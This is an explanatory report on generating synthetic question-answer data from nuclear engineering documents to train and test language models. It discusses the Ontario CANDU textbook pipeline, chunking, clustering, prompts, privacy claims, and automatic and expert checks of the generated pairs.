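# Synthetic question-answer data for training and testing language models in nuclear engineering

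## Why question-answer data is scarce in nuclear engineering and what worries experts

Synthetic question-answer data consists of questions and answers that a language model has written, usually from passages of real documents, to train or test other language models. In nuclear engineering, those documents are safety analysis reports, licences, regulatory guides, training handbooks and textbooks. Since 2025, a Canadian utility, two US national laboratories and several universities have published work with such data. The industry has an enormous amount of text but very few ready-made questions with answers, and writing them by hand is slow.

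An error from Idaho National Laboratory gives an idea of the difficulty. Mapes, Al Rashdan and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Interpret Technical Specifications*, tested whether language models could help to draft a license amendment request, the document a US plant submits to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) when a planned change needs the regulator's approval. They asked a model about the containment spray system, which sprays water into the sealed building around the reactor. Does it increase or decrease the peak pressure there during a loss-of-coolant accident or an MSLB? The model answered that the spray decreases the pressure, which is right, and explained correctly that the water condenses the steam. But it spelled out MSLB as "Minor Stationary Leak". The letters stand for main steam-line break, the rupture of a large pipe that carries steam towards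 the turbine. Mapes and colleagues concluded that the answer could not go into a request, although a reader who checked only its conclusion would have let it through. (People slip on these letters too: the Idaho team's own list of acronyms has "main steam link break".)

### Language models, chunks and pairs

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes which words are likely to follow. During training on a huge body of text, the model predicts each next token (a word or part of a word), and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, to make the correct token slightly more probable. Training produces only these weights, not a table of facts. When a term was rare in the training text, the model still produces a likely-looking continuation, and for MSLB it produced one that leaves the B unexplained. A hallucination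 is a fluent statement that is false or has no support in its source.

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised dataset. Mapes and colleagues adjusted all 3.82 billion weights of a small Microsoft model on NRC documents, and a run typically took three weeks on the laboratory's high-performance computers. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, needs much less computation because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, with d rows and k columns, LoRA replaces W with W + sBA, where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and s is a fixed scaling number. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 and r = 8, W holds a million numbers while B and A together hold 16,000. Lee (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications*,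 used r = 8 to adapt a small Google model to boiling water reactors. Lee chose LoRA both to save computation and because full fine-tuning can overwrite what a model learnt earlier, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies a language model with relevant passages from a set of documents without changing the model's weights. Engineers first split the documents into chunks, short passages that a model can process and a search can find. *From Naïve RAG to Deep Agentic Retrieval* (de Costa, Anwar and colleagues, 2026) describes chunks of 500 to 800 tokens at the utility Ontario Power Generation. An embedding model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. When a user asks a question, the system computes the question's embedding u and compares it with the embedding v of each chunk,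 usually by cosine similarity, u·v / (|u||v|), which approaches 1 as u and v get closer to pointing in the same direction. The system then gives the language model the question and the best-matching chunks. The Idaho model that garbled MSLB was using RAG and had been given a retrieved passage on containment spray.

Chunks are necessary because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Anwar's master's thesis at Dalhousie University, *Training and Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models* (2025), puts the limit at 4,096 tokens for early versions of ChatGPT and more than 100,000 for later models, still far too few for a plant's records. De Costa and colleagues found that even when the text fits within the limit, answers can get worse as more irrelevant text surrounds the relevant passage.

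Question-answer pairs are used to train and test language models. In training, fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights so that its reply to the question moves closer to the given answer. In testing, the model receives only the question, and a person, a simple program or another language model (the grading model) compares its reply with the reference answer. A language model that writes the pairs is called the generator model. Anwar likens language models to "highly capable interns", who learn better from material divided into digestible topics and questions than from a heap of documents.

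Question-answer data is not strictly necessary for training, since models can also train on plain text, but the results of doing so have been rough. The Idaho team fine-tuned its Microsoft model on unmodified NRC documents. When asked for a single paragraph, the model produced a near copy of another plant's text, followed by pages of irrelevant material. In *Towards Secure and Private Language Models for Nuclear Power Plants*, Anwar, de Costa and colleagues (2025) trained a small model from scratch on one public textbook. It learned the vocabulary but did not always produce coherent sentences, and they listed richer text and training on instructions among the things the model lacked. Neither experiment isolates the format of the data as the cause. The need for question-answer data is clearer in testing, because nobody can mark a model's answer without a reference answer to compare it with.

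### What is scarce

Text about nuclear engineering is plentiful. Mapes and colleagues report that ADAMS, the NRC's document system, offers access to more than two million bibliographic citations. POWER's *Artificial Intelligence Has Entered the Nuclear Industry* reports that the start-up Atomic Canyon used 53 million pages from ADAMS to build a search model. Anyone can download the operating licences of most US reactors, including the technical specifications that set their limits, and the final safety analysis reports, which have about 18 chapters, often of a hundred pages or more each. The US Department of Energy's Fundamentals Handbooks are also public. Lee used public reports on reactor systems and severe accidents from the International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency. *The Essential CANDU*, the textbook used in the Ontario work, covers Canada's heavy-water reactors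 and is free to read.

Hardly any nuclear engineering text is written as questions and answers. *Unlocking the Potential of Large Language Models in the Nuclear Industry* (Anwar, Lau and colleagues, 2025) starts its case for synthetic data from this gap. The main exception is a pair of question banks that the NRC kept for the Generic Fundamentals Examination, a multiple-choice test for future reactor operators. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (Hwang, Lee and Alam, 2026) counted 4,289 items in the two banks, but only 3,227 with distinct wording. The questions cover components, reactor theory and thermodynamics, but not the technical specifications, site-specific rules and emergency procedures that much of the licensing and operating work involves. The NRC ended the examination programme in March 2022.

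Other text is not public. Hwang and colleagues describe vendor manuals and utility procedures as either proprietary or sparsely indexed. Even the licensing record is incomplete. Each plant's technical specifications have a companion document, the bases, which gives the reasons for every limit. The NRC does not usually require plants to publish it, so outsiders must rely on the generic bases for each reactor design. The calculations behind a plant's numerical limits are not public either. There may be much more non-public text than public text. NEI Magazine reports that a single Californian plant, Diablo Canyon, has over two billion pages of legacy documents.

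Confidentiality also restricts how the owners of the documents can use them. Ontario Power Generation cannot send sensitive regulatory data to cloud services outside Canada, and Hwang and colleagues note that rules often bar utilities and national laboratories from sending plant text to any outside model provider. A plant with the best source material may therefore be unable to use the strongest model to generate question-answer pairs from it.

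Public documents are difficult to use as tests because developers of general models have probably trained on them already. A model that has already seen the answers can score well without being able to do anything new. This overlap between training and test material is called contamination. Mapes and colleagues could not find a way to avoid this for power uprates, the licence changes that let a reactor run at higher output, because every uprate document was public and the NRC had approved no uprate after their models' training dates.

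People who could write or check the pairs are also scarce, though the evidence is indirect because the studies report numbers of pairs and pages, not experts or their hours. *NuclearQAv2* (Yuchi, Kucer and colleagues, 2026), a test from Los Alamos National Laboratory, points to its predecessor, NuclearQA. Experts wrote all the questions for that test, which had 100 pairs, and a person had to grade every reply on a five-step scale. In the Idaho research, an expert with professional nuclear knowledge assessed one short section of a machine-written request because that was a manageable amount of work, and only spot-checked the version of about 150 pages.

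### The case for generating the pairs

Proponents think language models can overcome all these obstacles. Anwar and colleagues argue that a model can turn a limited stock of documents into a large number of pairs, do the structuring that would otherwise need a specialist, and protect privacy, because the pairs are new text and not extracts from sensitive records. They demonstrated this with a pipeline that drew on the CANDU textbook. They still want expert review, which they call the gold standard for a sensitive field, but they consider it too resource-intensive to apply to everything and want automatic checks to do part of the work. Yuchi and colleagues make a more modest argument for using models to help write tests. Experts write good questions but are expensive, models write many questions of uneven quality, and a mixture may have some of the advantages of both.

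The argument from volume is sound within its limits, but the argument from privacy is much weaker. A generator model has to process a confidential passage before it can write about it, and a faithful answer repeats what the passage says. Anwar's thesis itself includes a warning that customers of commercial model services cannot see how those services process or store data. The protection therefore depends on where the generator runs and who receives the question-answer pairs, which cannot be tested with a public textbook.

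Some members of the same Ontario group have since become less enthusiastic about using generated pairs for training. De Costa and colleagues judged in 2026 that, for large collections that keep changing, giving a model documents with each question was more practical than fine-tuning, because a fine-tuned model's knowledge stops at the end of its training. They worked with electricity rate cases rather than reactor safety documents, but safety documents also change. If they are right, generated pairs are still useful for testing, including testing retrieval systems.

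### What could go wrong with them

Mapes and colleagues call language models' hallucinations "often subtle and difficult to detect", and Hwang and colleagues regard them as the obstacle common to every nuclear use of these models. In an example from Anwar's thesis, ChatGPT-3.5 was asked how long Class III power, one of the grades of electrical supply in a CANDU plant, can be interrupted. The textbook answer is up to 5 minutes. The model's answer was up to 72 hours, more than 800 times as long, with an explanation that this left time for maintenance and repairs and a caution that the figure might vary with the plant's safety protocols. A careful engineer might have added the same caution, which shows why a reviewer cannot judge an answer by its tone. The same model answered correctly when it was given the textbook passage. ChatGPT-3.5 is several generations old, so this case does not show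 how often current models make such errors.

Nuclear vocabulary makes such errors more likely. De Costa's (2025) thesis on CANDU plants describes dense site-specific jargon and acronyms with several definitions, both of which are under-represented in public training data. Atomic Canyon's founder made a similar point to POWER about general models and NRC documents. He sells a product that addresses the problem, but the Idaho acronym supports his claim.

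A chunk may lose the conditions under which its statement holds. Technical rules often appear far from their exceptions. *RAGSmith* (2025), a study of retrieval methods, gives the example of a manual with a safety override in section 2.3 and the exceptions in Appendix B. *RegGuard* (2026), on pharmaceutical regulation, warns that cutting text by length or paragraph often splits clauses that belong together. *Think Inside the Chunk* (2026) deals with a United Nations vehicle regulation whose paragraphs refer to other paragraphs, which refer to others in turn. Its method follows the whole chain and attaches what it finds to each chunk. These three sources come from outside the nuclear field and concern search more than writing question-answer pairs. In the nuclear field, de Costa and colleagues list poor chunk boundaries among the reasons their first system failed to find what it needed.

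Nuclear licensing documents have the same structure. Mapes and colleagues traced a figure of 102% of rated thermal power in one plant's request. The request cites a section of the technical specifications, but the figure appears in the generic bases for that section and apparently not in the specifications themselves. A generator model given only the specifications could write a faithful answer and still miss the number. Lee sensibly instructed his generator to use only the supplied text, to prevent hallucination, but that instruction cannot restore a condition that was lost when the text was cut.

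A value from one plant may be wrong for another. Mapes and colleagues gave a model sections from other plants' requests and asked it to write the equivalent for the Joseph M. Farley plant in Alabama. The model gave the maximum temperature of the water returning to the reactor as 554.2 °F, but the correct figure for Farley is 541.1 °F. The researchers could not tell whether the model had copied the number from another plant or made it up. When they repeated the exercise with Farley's own documents available for retrieval, the model gave 553.8 °F, which was also wrong. Correct values can differ widely between plants. The containment design pressure is 59 pounds per square inch at Oconee, 54 at Farley, 50 at Braidwood and 15 at Catawba. Even within the Millstone site, it is 54 at Unit 2 and 45 at Unit 3. A question-answer pair that asks for "the containment design pressure" without naming the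 unit may match its source passage but teach a model the wrong value for most of the fleet.

A model trained on synthetic data may learn the generator's errors. Anwar and colleagues list hallucination among the dangers of such data, and also warn that a generated dataset can inherit biases from the generator's own training. Fine-tuning treats the answer in each pair as correct, so if a generator writes "Minor Stationary Leak" in an answer, training pushes the next model towards the same phrase. Hwang and colleagues later noticed a less obvious source of error in their own work. Their generator wrote step-by-step explanations of correct examination answers using certain handbook passages, but one version of their training paired these explanations with passages from a different search. Some explanations may therefore state facts that the accompanying passages do not contain, which would train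 a model to go beyond its sources. The harm from such errors has to be measured, since a few bad pairs among thousands might have no visible effect.

A test written by a model may have the same blind spots as the model it tests. Mapes and colleagues had one model write 450 questions from a single license amendment request. They did not let any model grade its own answers, and they did not use the question writer as a grader because it might mark down valid answers that differed from a particular wording. Yuchi and colleagues were less strict. Meta's Llama 3 70B wrote some of their questions and was also one of the nine models they tested. They say the age of Llama 3 70B limited the quality of the questions.

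Using separate models deals with favouritism, but models from different companies may still have learnt from much the same public text and be weak on the same closed or rare material. If the generator misses an exception in a chunk, it will not ask about it, and a tested model with the same weakness will not lose marks for it. Comparing scores on generated questions with scores on questions that experts wrote independently would show whether this happens, but it requires paying the experts.

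## How question-answer pairs are generated from chunks of nuclear documents

The Ontario pipeline, published in June 2025, is the easiest to follow because Anwar's thesis prints its main prompts (the instructions given to a language model) in full. Anwar and colleagues extract the text of a textbook, cut it into chunks, have a language model summarise each chunk, and group the chunks by topic. A generator model then receives chunks with their summaries and writes as many question-answer pairs as it can. The published account includes five sample pairs but no count of the chunks or pairs.

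### From the textbook to chunks

The pipeline starts with *The Essential CANDU*, a 21-chapter textbook from the University Network of Excellence in Nuclear Engineering (UNENE) for final-year undergraduates and people new to the industry. The book is a PDF, a format that mostly records where each character sits on the page, not which characters make up a paragraph or table row. To recover that structure, Anwar and colleagues used Azure Document Intelligence, a Microsoft service that extracts the text and marks the breaks between paragraphs, sections and chapters.

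Extraction errors carry through to every later step. De Costa and colleagues say that character recognition, table reading and layout handling limit the quality of the text a search system can use, and the same must hold for a generator model. If the extraction shifts a column of voltages down by one row, the generator will write a well-formed question with the wrong voltage as its answer. Equations can be faulty even before extraction. UNENE's revision history records an equation that was missing from chapter 5 until November 2014, and a rebuild of every PDF in 2017 because of problems with equation fonts on Apple devices.

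The book itself also contains errors. UNENE last revised the complete PDF in April 2017 and a separate list of errata in February 2020, so anyone who processes only the PDF may turn known mistakes into reference answers. Anwar and colleagues do not mention the errata.

The next step is to cut the text into chunks, and Anwar describes several established methods. The simpler ones cut at the ends of sentences or into windows of a fixed length, such as 512 tokens, which often overlap so that a thought cut off in one window is complete in the next. More elaborate methods cut where the topic changes, or cut more finely where the text is dense with information. For the textbook, Anwar kept the existing section breaks and ordered the chunks by page number. This suits a textbook, where a section usually covers one subject, but it gives little control over chunk length. A section break can also separate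 a number from the caution that applies to it, as happens with the voltages in chapter 11.

### Summaries

A language model then summarises each chunk. Anwar's prompt first describes the textbook and its readers, so that the model pitches the summary at the right technical depth. It then lists seven headings: technical terms, system components, operating processes, safety protocols, history, quantitative data, and illustrations. The summaries are meant to bring out the main points for the clustering and for the generator model. The heading for quantitative data makes the model less likely to miss a single important number in the middle of a long chunk.

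The headings can also lead the summarising model to add material that the textbook does not contain. Only the history heading includes the words "if applicable". Under the others, the model has to define each term and explain the importance of each safety measure. If the passage does not do so, the model can only use what it learnt in training or make something up. The generator model then receives the summary under the label "Extracted Structured Information from the Text", with nothing to distinguish the textbook's definitions from those the summarising model supplied. Under the illustrations heading, the summarising model has to describe each figure and explain its relevance, but the prompt contains only text, so it has to work from captions and passing references.

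### Embeddings and clusters

Anwar and colleagues use text-embedding-ada-002, accessed through Microsoft's cloud, to turn each chunk into an embedding of 1,536 numbers. They then cluster the embeddings to bring together related information that is scattered across chunks. They reason that a technical book often covers the same concept in several places in slightly different words, and that a generator given only one of those passages will write an incomplete answer.

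K-means sorts the chunks into clusters by their embeddings. The user chooses the number of clusters, K, and the program picks K of the embeddings at random as starting centres. It assigns every chunk to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its assigned chunks, and repeats both steps until the centres stop moving. Suppose four chunks had embeddings of a single number each: 1, 2, 9 and 10. With K = 2 and starting centres at 1 and 2, the chunk at 1 forms one cluster and the other three form the second. The centres then move to the cluster averages, 1 and 7. The chunk at 2 is now nearer to the centre at 1, so it joins that cluster. The centres move to 1.5 and 9.5 and stay there.

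What K-means tries to minimise is the within-cluster sum of squares,

J = Σ |x − μ|²,

where x is a chunk's embedding, μ is the centre of its cluster, and the sum runs over all the chunks. In the example, each chunk ends up 0.5 away from its centre, so J = 4 × 0.25 = 1.

The lowest possible J falls as K grows, reaching zero when every chunk has its own cluster, so minimising J cannot be used to choose the number of clusters. The usual method is to plot J against K and find the elbow, the point where the steep fall ends. For the four chunks, the lowest possible J is 65 with one cluster, 1 with two, 0.5 with three and 0 with four, so the elbow is clearly at two. Anwar drew this plot for the textbook and put the elbow at six, since further clusters reduced J only slightly. Real curves often bend more gradually than the one for the four chunks, so choosing the elbow is partly a matter of judgement.

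Anwar and colleagues offer a t-SNE plot as evidence that the clusters are good. The plot is a two-dimensional picture of the embeddings that tries to keep near neighbours close together, and the six clusters appear in it as well-separated patches. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the plot and the clusters come from the same embeddings. It shows that the chunks fall into groups, but not whether the grouping improves the question-answer pairs. The team reports no comparison of pairs generated with and without the grouping, which would be needed to test this.

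It is also unclear how the clusters reach the generator model. The prompt has a slot for "chunks", plural, and a warning that information may be spread over several places, but the published code has no input for a cluster. The 21-chapter book is divided into only six clusters, so if the generator received a whole cluster at once, most of the text would be irrelevant to any one question. If it received a single chunk at a time, the clustering would have no effect. Presumably the team gave it several chunks at a time, but not a whole cluster.

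Passages on Class I and Class II electrical power share nearly all their vocabulary, so they probably have similar embeddings and land in the same cluster. Having both in one prompt helps a generator write a comparison, but it also increases the risk that the generator will confuse their voltages.

### The generation prompt

The code in Anwar's thesis sends the chunks and summaries to GPT-4 with a one-line prompt. The thesis prints a longer prompt a few pages earlier, so the code is probably a simplified illustration. The longer prompt includes the textbook's name, the original text, the summary and a list of ten question categories: definitions, explanations, multi-step analysis, calculations, troubleshooting, comparisons, history, diagrams, safety regulation and open-ended design. Anwar wanted this variety so that a model trained on the pairs would learn more than definitions.

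The method works best for recall questions. For example, "What is the purpose of the calandria in a CANDU reactor?" has a short answer (the calandria is the tank that holds the heavy water that slows the neutrons), and a chunk about the calandria almost certainly contains it. For questions that require an explanation, the chunk has to contain more information. One sample question is about the advantages and disadvantages of refuelling the reactor while it runs, but a textbook section might well describe the process and its advantages and leave the disadvantages to another chapter.

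The chunk may not contain the answer to a multi-step analytical question. Anwar's examples include the sequence of plant responses to a pressure drop in a fuel channel, and the corrective actions needed when a control rod does not insert fully. The answers depend on the size of the pressure drop, the settings of the control and shutdown systems, and the plant's procedures. The book may cover some of these details in other chapters and omit the rest. UNENE says the book is "not a product description of CANDU per se", yet the prompt also includes an example question about the step-by-step procedure for safely shutting down a CANDU reactor, which belongs in a station's operating manuals.

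Anwar's prompt asks for as many pairs as possible and for complete answers, but it does not tell the generator to skip a category when the text has no answer. A capable model will usually fill the gap from its general knowledge. The finished pair still cites the textbook, and a reviewer who opens the cited page will not find the reasoning there. Going beyond the wording of the text can be useful, because training data that only repeats single sentences teaches little reasoning, and analytical questions are meant to produce answers that combine facts from a passage to reach a new conclusion. General knowledge is also often right. In a separate experiment in the thesis, on answering questions with retrieved passages, Anwar told ChatGPT-3.5, "Please do not use any external information," but the generation prompt has no such instruction.

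Questions about diagrams are even harder to defend. One example in the prompt is about the function of a labelled component in a figure, but neither the generator nor a tested model that receives only the question has access to the figure. Calculation questions can also omit information needed for the answer. In one example answer in the prompt, water flows through a fuel channel at 5 kg/s and warms by 10 °C, and the heat transfer is 210 kW. The arithmetic is right, but it relies on a specific heat of 4.2 kJ/kg·K that the question does not give. Specific heat varies with temperature, so a careful engineer could get a different answer and be marked wrong.

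The output is JSON, a plain-text format with labelled fields that other programs can read. Each entry has a question, an answer and a source reference, so that a reviewer can trace the pair back to a page. But the generator model also writes the reference, and can get it wrong just as it can the question or answer. The prompt's examples may make such errors more likely, because some cite files named "CANDU_Operations.pdf" and "CANDU_SafetyAnalysis.pdf", although the pipeline's only source is a textbook. A model that imitates these examples closely could produce a convincing reference to a document it was never given.

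### Five pairs on electrical power

The five sample pairs in the paper come from pages 14 and 15 of chapter 11, on electrical systems. Electrical Engineering Portal's *Internal electrical systems within nuclear power plant stations (power sources)* covers the same material. It credits UNENE and two specialists, Jin Jiang and Alek Josefowicz, and some of its sentences match the generated answers almost word for word, so it is very probably the chapter's text or close to it. Readers can therefore trace the pairs from source to answer.

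A CANDU plant sorts its electrical power into four classes by how long the equipment can do without it. Class I equipment can never lose power, Class II equipment can lose it for about 4 milliseconds, Class III for up to 5 minutes, and Class IV indefinitely. In normal operation, Class IV power from the plant's own generator or the grid feeds Class III. Rectifiers turn some of the Class III supply into direct current for Class I and keep a set of batteries charged. Inverters turn direct current from Class I back into alternating current for Class II, which runs the control computers among other things.

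Two of the generated pairs ask for voltages, and the answers match the article exactly: 48, 220/250 and 400 volts for Class I, and 120 and 600 volts for Class II. Each begins with "In CANDU plants", as though the figures applied to all of them. But according to a much earlier section of the article, on sources of power, voltage levels may differ between plants to meet national requirements. A generator that works from the passages on Class I and Class II does not receive that caveat, so its answers are faithful to their chunks but more general than the book supports.

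The generated answer on the role of Class II power is less precise than the article. According to the article, Class II supplies equipment that can tolerate interruptions "on the order of milliseconds", but the generated answer has only "brief power interruptions". Most people would also call five minutes brief, and that is the limit for Class III, 75,000 times as long as the limit for Class II. A student who learnt the generated answer could not tell the two classes apart by the length of interruption allowed, which is the property that defines them.

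The pair about a failure of Class II contains a more serious change. In the article, Class III power supports Class II distribution if the inverters cannot supply a particular bus (a shared conductor that feeds a group of equipment). The generated question is about what happens when *Class II power* fails to supply a bus, which moves the cause of the failure from the inverters to Class II power itself. The generated answer is that Class III takes over to ensure a continuous supply and maintain safe operation, but the article's passage does not mention continuity. The pair on the role of Class II, however, correctly repeats the article's statement that the reactor will shut down immediately if Class II power is lost.

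The two answers look contradictory. In one, Class II fails and Class III keeps the plant running safely, and in the other, Class II fails and the reactor shuts down. The article is consistent because it treats a failed inverter, which has a backup, separately from a loss of Class II power. A specialist would probably read the generated pairs that way too, but a model under training doesn't have that distinction to rely on and has to learn two different outcomes for failures described in very similar terms.

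The remaining pair, on why Class I power is essential, is accurate but incomplete. Its answer mentions direct current for critical systems and the automatic shutdown if Class I is lost, but leaves out that the equipment can never go without power, which is why Class I exists.

None of these answers contains an invention as large as the 72-hour interruption that ChatGPT-3.5 produced without the textbook, partly because the generator was given the source text. The team's automatic scores would not detect the smaller shifts, because they measure only the questions. Five pairs that the researchers picked themselves also cannot be used to estimate an error rate. These pairs come from the easier of the ten categories and include no calculation, troubleshooting scenario or real multi-step analysis. The question about a Class II failure seems to require analysis, but a single sentence of the source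 answers it.

### How other projects cut and prompt

Other groups have made different choices at almost every step. Two of them describe their methods in enough detail for a comparison.

| | Anwar and colleagues | Lee | Yuchi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | One CANDU textbook | Documents on boiling water reactors | One general textbook on nuclear engineering |
| Chunks | The book's own breaks | About 800 characters | Portions of text, length not given |
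| Generator model | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
| Type of answer | Ten categories, any length | Free text | Yes/no, true/false or a few words |
| Main restriction | Complete and accurate answers | Answers from the supplied text only | Questions that make sense without the text |

An 800-character chunk is about 120 words, which is short for this kind of writing. If one cut the article's passage on Class I power this way, starting at its first sentence, the first chunk would end at about the point where the batteries take over without interruption after a loss of Class III power. The batteries last only about 60 minutes, but that fact is in the next sentence, outside the chunk. Under Lee's rule that the generator must use only the supplied text, its answer would be faithful to the chunk but would describe seamless backup with no time limit. Longer chunks reduce this risk, but they contain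 more details that the generator can miss.

Yuchi and colleagues were writing a test, so each question had to be clear to a model that had never seen the passage. They excluded questions about a document's structure or the location of something in it, which rules out most of the diagram questions in the Ontario prompt. Unlike Anwar's prompt, their pipeline allowed a passage to produce no questions, and it discarded the results if the passage could not yield questions that met the criteria. The researchers then removed incomplete or ambiguous pairs by hand. They did not trust the generator with calculations, so they took the numerical questions from the textbook's exercises. For extraction they used Nougat, which recovers mathematical expressions as well as prose, and they left out the images.

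These restrictions limit the range of the question-answer pairs. An answer of a few words is easy to mark, but it is too short to include the condition under which it holds, which was the important part in the Class II case. The Ontario prompt allows long answers with conditions, but the generator still omitted some of the conditions.

### Whether the pairs protect confidential text

Anwar and colleagues write that, besides producing new text, the method ensures compliance with the industry's rules and lets organisations build training sets "without exposing proprietary or classified content". Anwar's thesis contains the stronger claim that synthetic generation "avoids the direct use of sensitive or classified information".

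The generation prompt includes the chunk's original text, so the generator uses the source directly. In the published version, extraction, embedding and generation all run on Microsoft's cloud services, which receive the text at each step.

The five sample pairs illustrate the objection. If chapter 11 had been a confidential design manual, anyone holding the pairs would know the voltages of two power systems, where Class II gets its backup, and that the loss of either class shuts the reactor down. The reference field would also identify the document and page. Neither rewording the pairs nor using a better generator would prevent this, because a pair must repeat the source correctly and specifically to teach a model anything.

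Some weaker versions of the claim are true. Generated pairs can leave out names and other incidental details that a copy of the document would include. An organisation can also inspect a set of pairs and release some of them, which is easier than clearing a whole manual. And because a few documents can yield many pairs, an organisation could clear only a few and keep the rest closed, though the pairs would then cover only what those few documents contain.

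In the later Ontario work on rate cases, De Costa and colleagues protected their data by keeping it in Canada. Their main provider's image-reading service did not meet Canadian data residency requirements, so they sent charts and figures to a model hosted in Canada. This model was weaker at general reasoning but good enough to extract information from the images and pass it on as text.

The CANDU textbook is public, so the demonstration could not leak confidential information from it. Anwar calls the book open-access, but UNENE reserves all rights. UNENE offers it for education and training with full attribution, and requires permission for reproduction beyond what Canadian copyright law allows. Generated answers that follow the book's wording as closely as those on Class II power may therefore raise a copyright question.

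Outside the nuclear field, *The Canary's Echo* (2025) is about auditing the privacy risks of text written by language models, and *Phantoms and Disclosures* (2026) presents a statistical framework for auditing synthetic data. Both draw on work on membership inference, in which an attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in the original data. Anwar and colleagues report no audit of this kind. The two privacy papers also cite research on differential privacy, a technique that adds calibrated randomness so that the output depends very little on any single record. It suits data such as medical records, whose general patterns are useful even when the individual cases are kept secret. In a plant's design documents, the secret is often the very fact that the question-answer pair is supposed to teach, so it is hard to see how the technique could protect that fact without making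 the pair useless.

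## Checking the generated pairs: automatic scores and expert review

Anwar and colleagues ran three automatic checks on the pairs they generated from the CANDU textbook: a plot of the questions' embeddings, a similarity score between each question and its chunk, and a measure of how varied the questions' wording is. None of these checks uses the answers. If someone swapped the voltages in the two sample pairs on Class I and Class II power, both answers would be wrong, but all three results would stay the same.

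### Three scores for the questions

The team made the plot with t-SNE, as they had for the chunks, and added five comparison questions. Four were about MLflow, a tool for managing machine-learning projects, and one was about Class IV power in nuclear plants. The MLflow questions landed far from most of the generated ones, and the Class IV question landed closer. This confirms that the generated questions are about power plants, as expected, since the generator had a power plant textbook in its prompt. Anwar and colleagues present the plot as a check of semantic diversity, but a comparison with five outside questions cannot measure how much the generated questions differ from one another. Two of the five published samples are the same question about voltage levels, asked once for Class I and once for Class II.

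The similarity score is the cosine measure that retrieval systems use, q·c / (|q||c|), where q is the question's embedding and c is the chunk's. If embeddings had only two numbers, a question at (3, 4) would score 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96 with a chunk at (4, 3) and 15 / (5 × 5) = 0.60 with a chunk at (5, 0). The researchers inspected by hand every question that scored below 0.80, so they would have checked the second pair. Most questions in the study scored high. Some that scored below 0.80 were relevant, but only to a small part of a long chunk, such as a question about the components of a circuit breaker in a chunk on electrical systems generally. The researchers do not report how many questions scored below 0.80 or whether they removed any.

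The circuit breaker example points to a bias in the score. A chunk's embedding reflects the whole chunk, so a vague question about its general subject can score higher than a precise question about one number in it. The precise question is usually more valuable in a nuclear dataset. The threshold still gives reviewers a starting point, and it should catch questions unrelated to their chunks.

The remaining score is Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly a text spreads its use over different words:

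H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of all the words in the question set that are word i. Take the four-word text "why trip why pump". "Why" has a share of one half and the other two words have a quarter each, so H = 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. Four different words would give 2 bits, and one word repeated four times would give 0.

In Anwar's thesis, the generated questions had a word entropy of 6.63 bits, the same as a text that uses 2^6.63, or about 99, different words equally often. Anwar considers this a reasonable level of variation, but gives no figure for the textbook or for human-written questions to compare it with. A list of 100 different words would score 6.64. Entropy also depends on the amount of text, so 6.63 is hard to interpret without the number of questions. By the same formula, the five published sample questions score about 4.7 bits, and no text of their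 length (66 words) could score above 6.04.

The entropy score ignores word order, so "Class III backs up Class II" and "Class II backs up Class III" get the same score. The thesis's code also splits the text only at spaces, which leaves punctuation attached to words. In the five samples, it would count "NPP" (nuclear power plant), "NPP?" and "NPP." as three different words, slightly overstating the variety.

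The thesis adds only one further measure, a word cloud showing the questions' most frequent words. Anwar already had ways to mark answers, because in an earlier chapter people and a language model marked ChatGPT's answers to questions about the same textbook. *Evaluating ChatGPT on Nuclear Domain-Specific Data* (2024) describes how the questions and reference answers for that kind of test were drawn from a careful reading of the book. Anwar and colleagues write that "multiple quality evaluation steps" ensure the generated data is accurate, but they do not report having people or a language model mark the generated pairs.

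### The missing condition in the Class II answers

The two sample answers about a failure of Class II power conflict, yet both passed the automatic scoring. In one, the reactor shuts down, while in the other, Class III takes over and safe operation continues. For the second answer, the question-answer generator had changed a failure of the inverters into a failure of Class II power itself. A later passage of the Electrical Engineering Portal article explains that automatic transfer systems monitor the inverters and, under certain conditions, switch a Class II bus directly to Class III.

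*CANDU Fundamentals* (2004), a training text on the same reactors, describes a related case. If the Class I supply fails, Class III can feed Class II "while high priority action is taken to restore the Class I supply", and operators normally start a standby generator and connect it to Class III. This is a stopgap during an urgent repair, which is less reassuring than the situation described in the generated answer.

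The pair doesn't specify which part has failed or mention that Class III has to be available. Class III can help when an inverter or its supply is at fault, because the Class II equipment can still receive power by another route. If Class III itself has failed, the Class I batteries carry the load for about 60 minutes, depending on the plant. According to the article, all Class I and Class II power would then be lost unless Class III came back in time. A model trained on the generated answer would learn that Class III is the remedy, but not that losing Class III can cause the problem.

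This question would probably score well on the Ontario checks because it shares most of its words with the source sentence, and replacing "the inverters" with "Class II power" should hardly change its embedding.

A pair can also be faithful to one source and wrong according to another. In *CANDU Fundamentals*, Class III loads can tolerate an interruption of one to three minutes, while the textbook material allows five. *CANDU Fundamentals* also calls Class II power uninterruptible, but the textbook material allows an interruption of 4 milliseconds. According to the article, electrical configurations vary slightly between stations. The five-minute figure is one of the hand-picked reference answers in *Evaluating ChatGPT on Nuclear Domain-Specific Data*, so human selection does not remove this problem.

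### Answering the question again

The oldest of the automatic checks that test answers comes from *Synthetic QA Corpora Generation with Roundtrip Consistency* (Alberti, Andor and colleagues, 2019), which used three models in sequence. The first picked a short answer from a passage, the second wrote a question to fit it, and the third answered that question from the passage without being given the original answer. If the two answers matched, the pair stayed in the dataset. In the paper's example, the passage states that Boston played in the first modern World Series in 1903. The chosen answer is "1903", the question is when the Red Sox first went to the World Series, and the third model also answers "1903".

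The filter kept 2.4 million pairs from 8 million passages in one version and 3.2 million in another, and models trained on the filtered pairs did better than models trained on unfiltered ones. But when the researchers read a small sample themselves, only 39% of 46 kept pairs were correct, compared with 16% of 44 discarded ones. Current generators are far better than those of 2019, so these percentages don't apply to them, but the method can still fail because two models can agree on a wrong answer.

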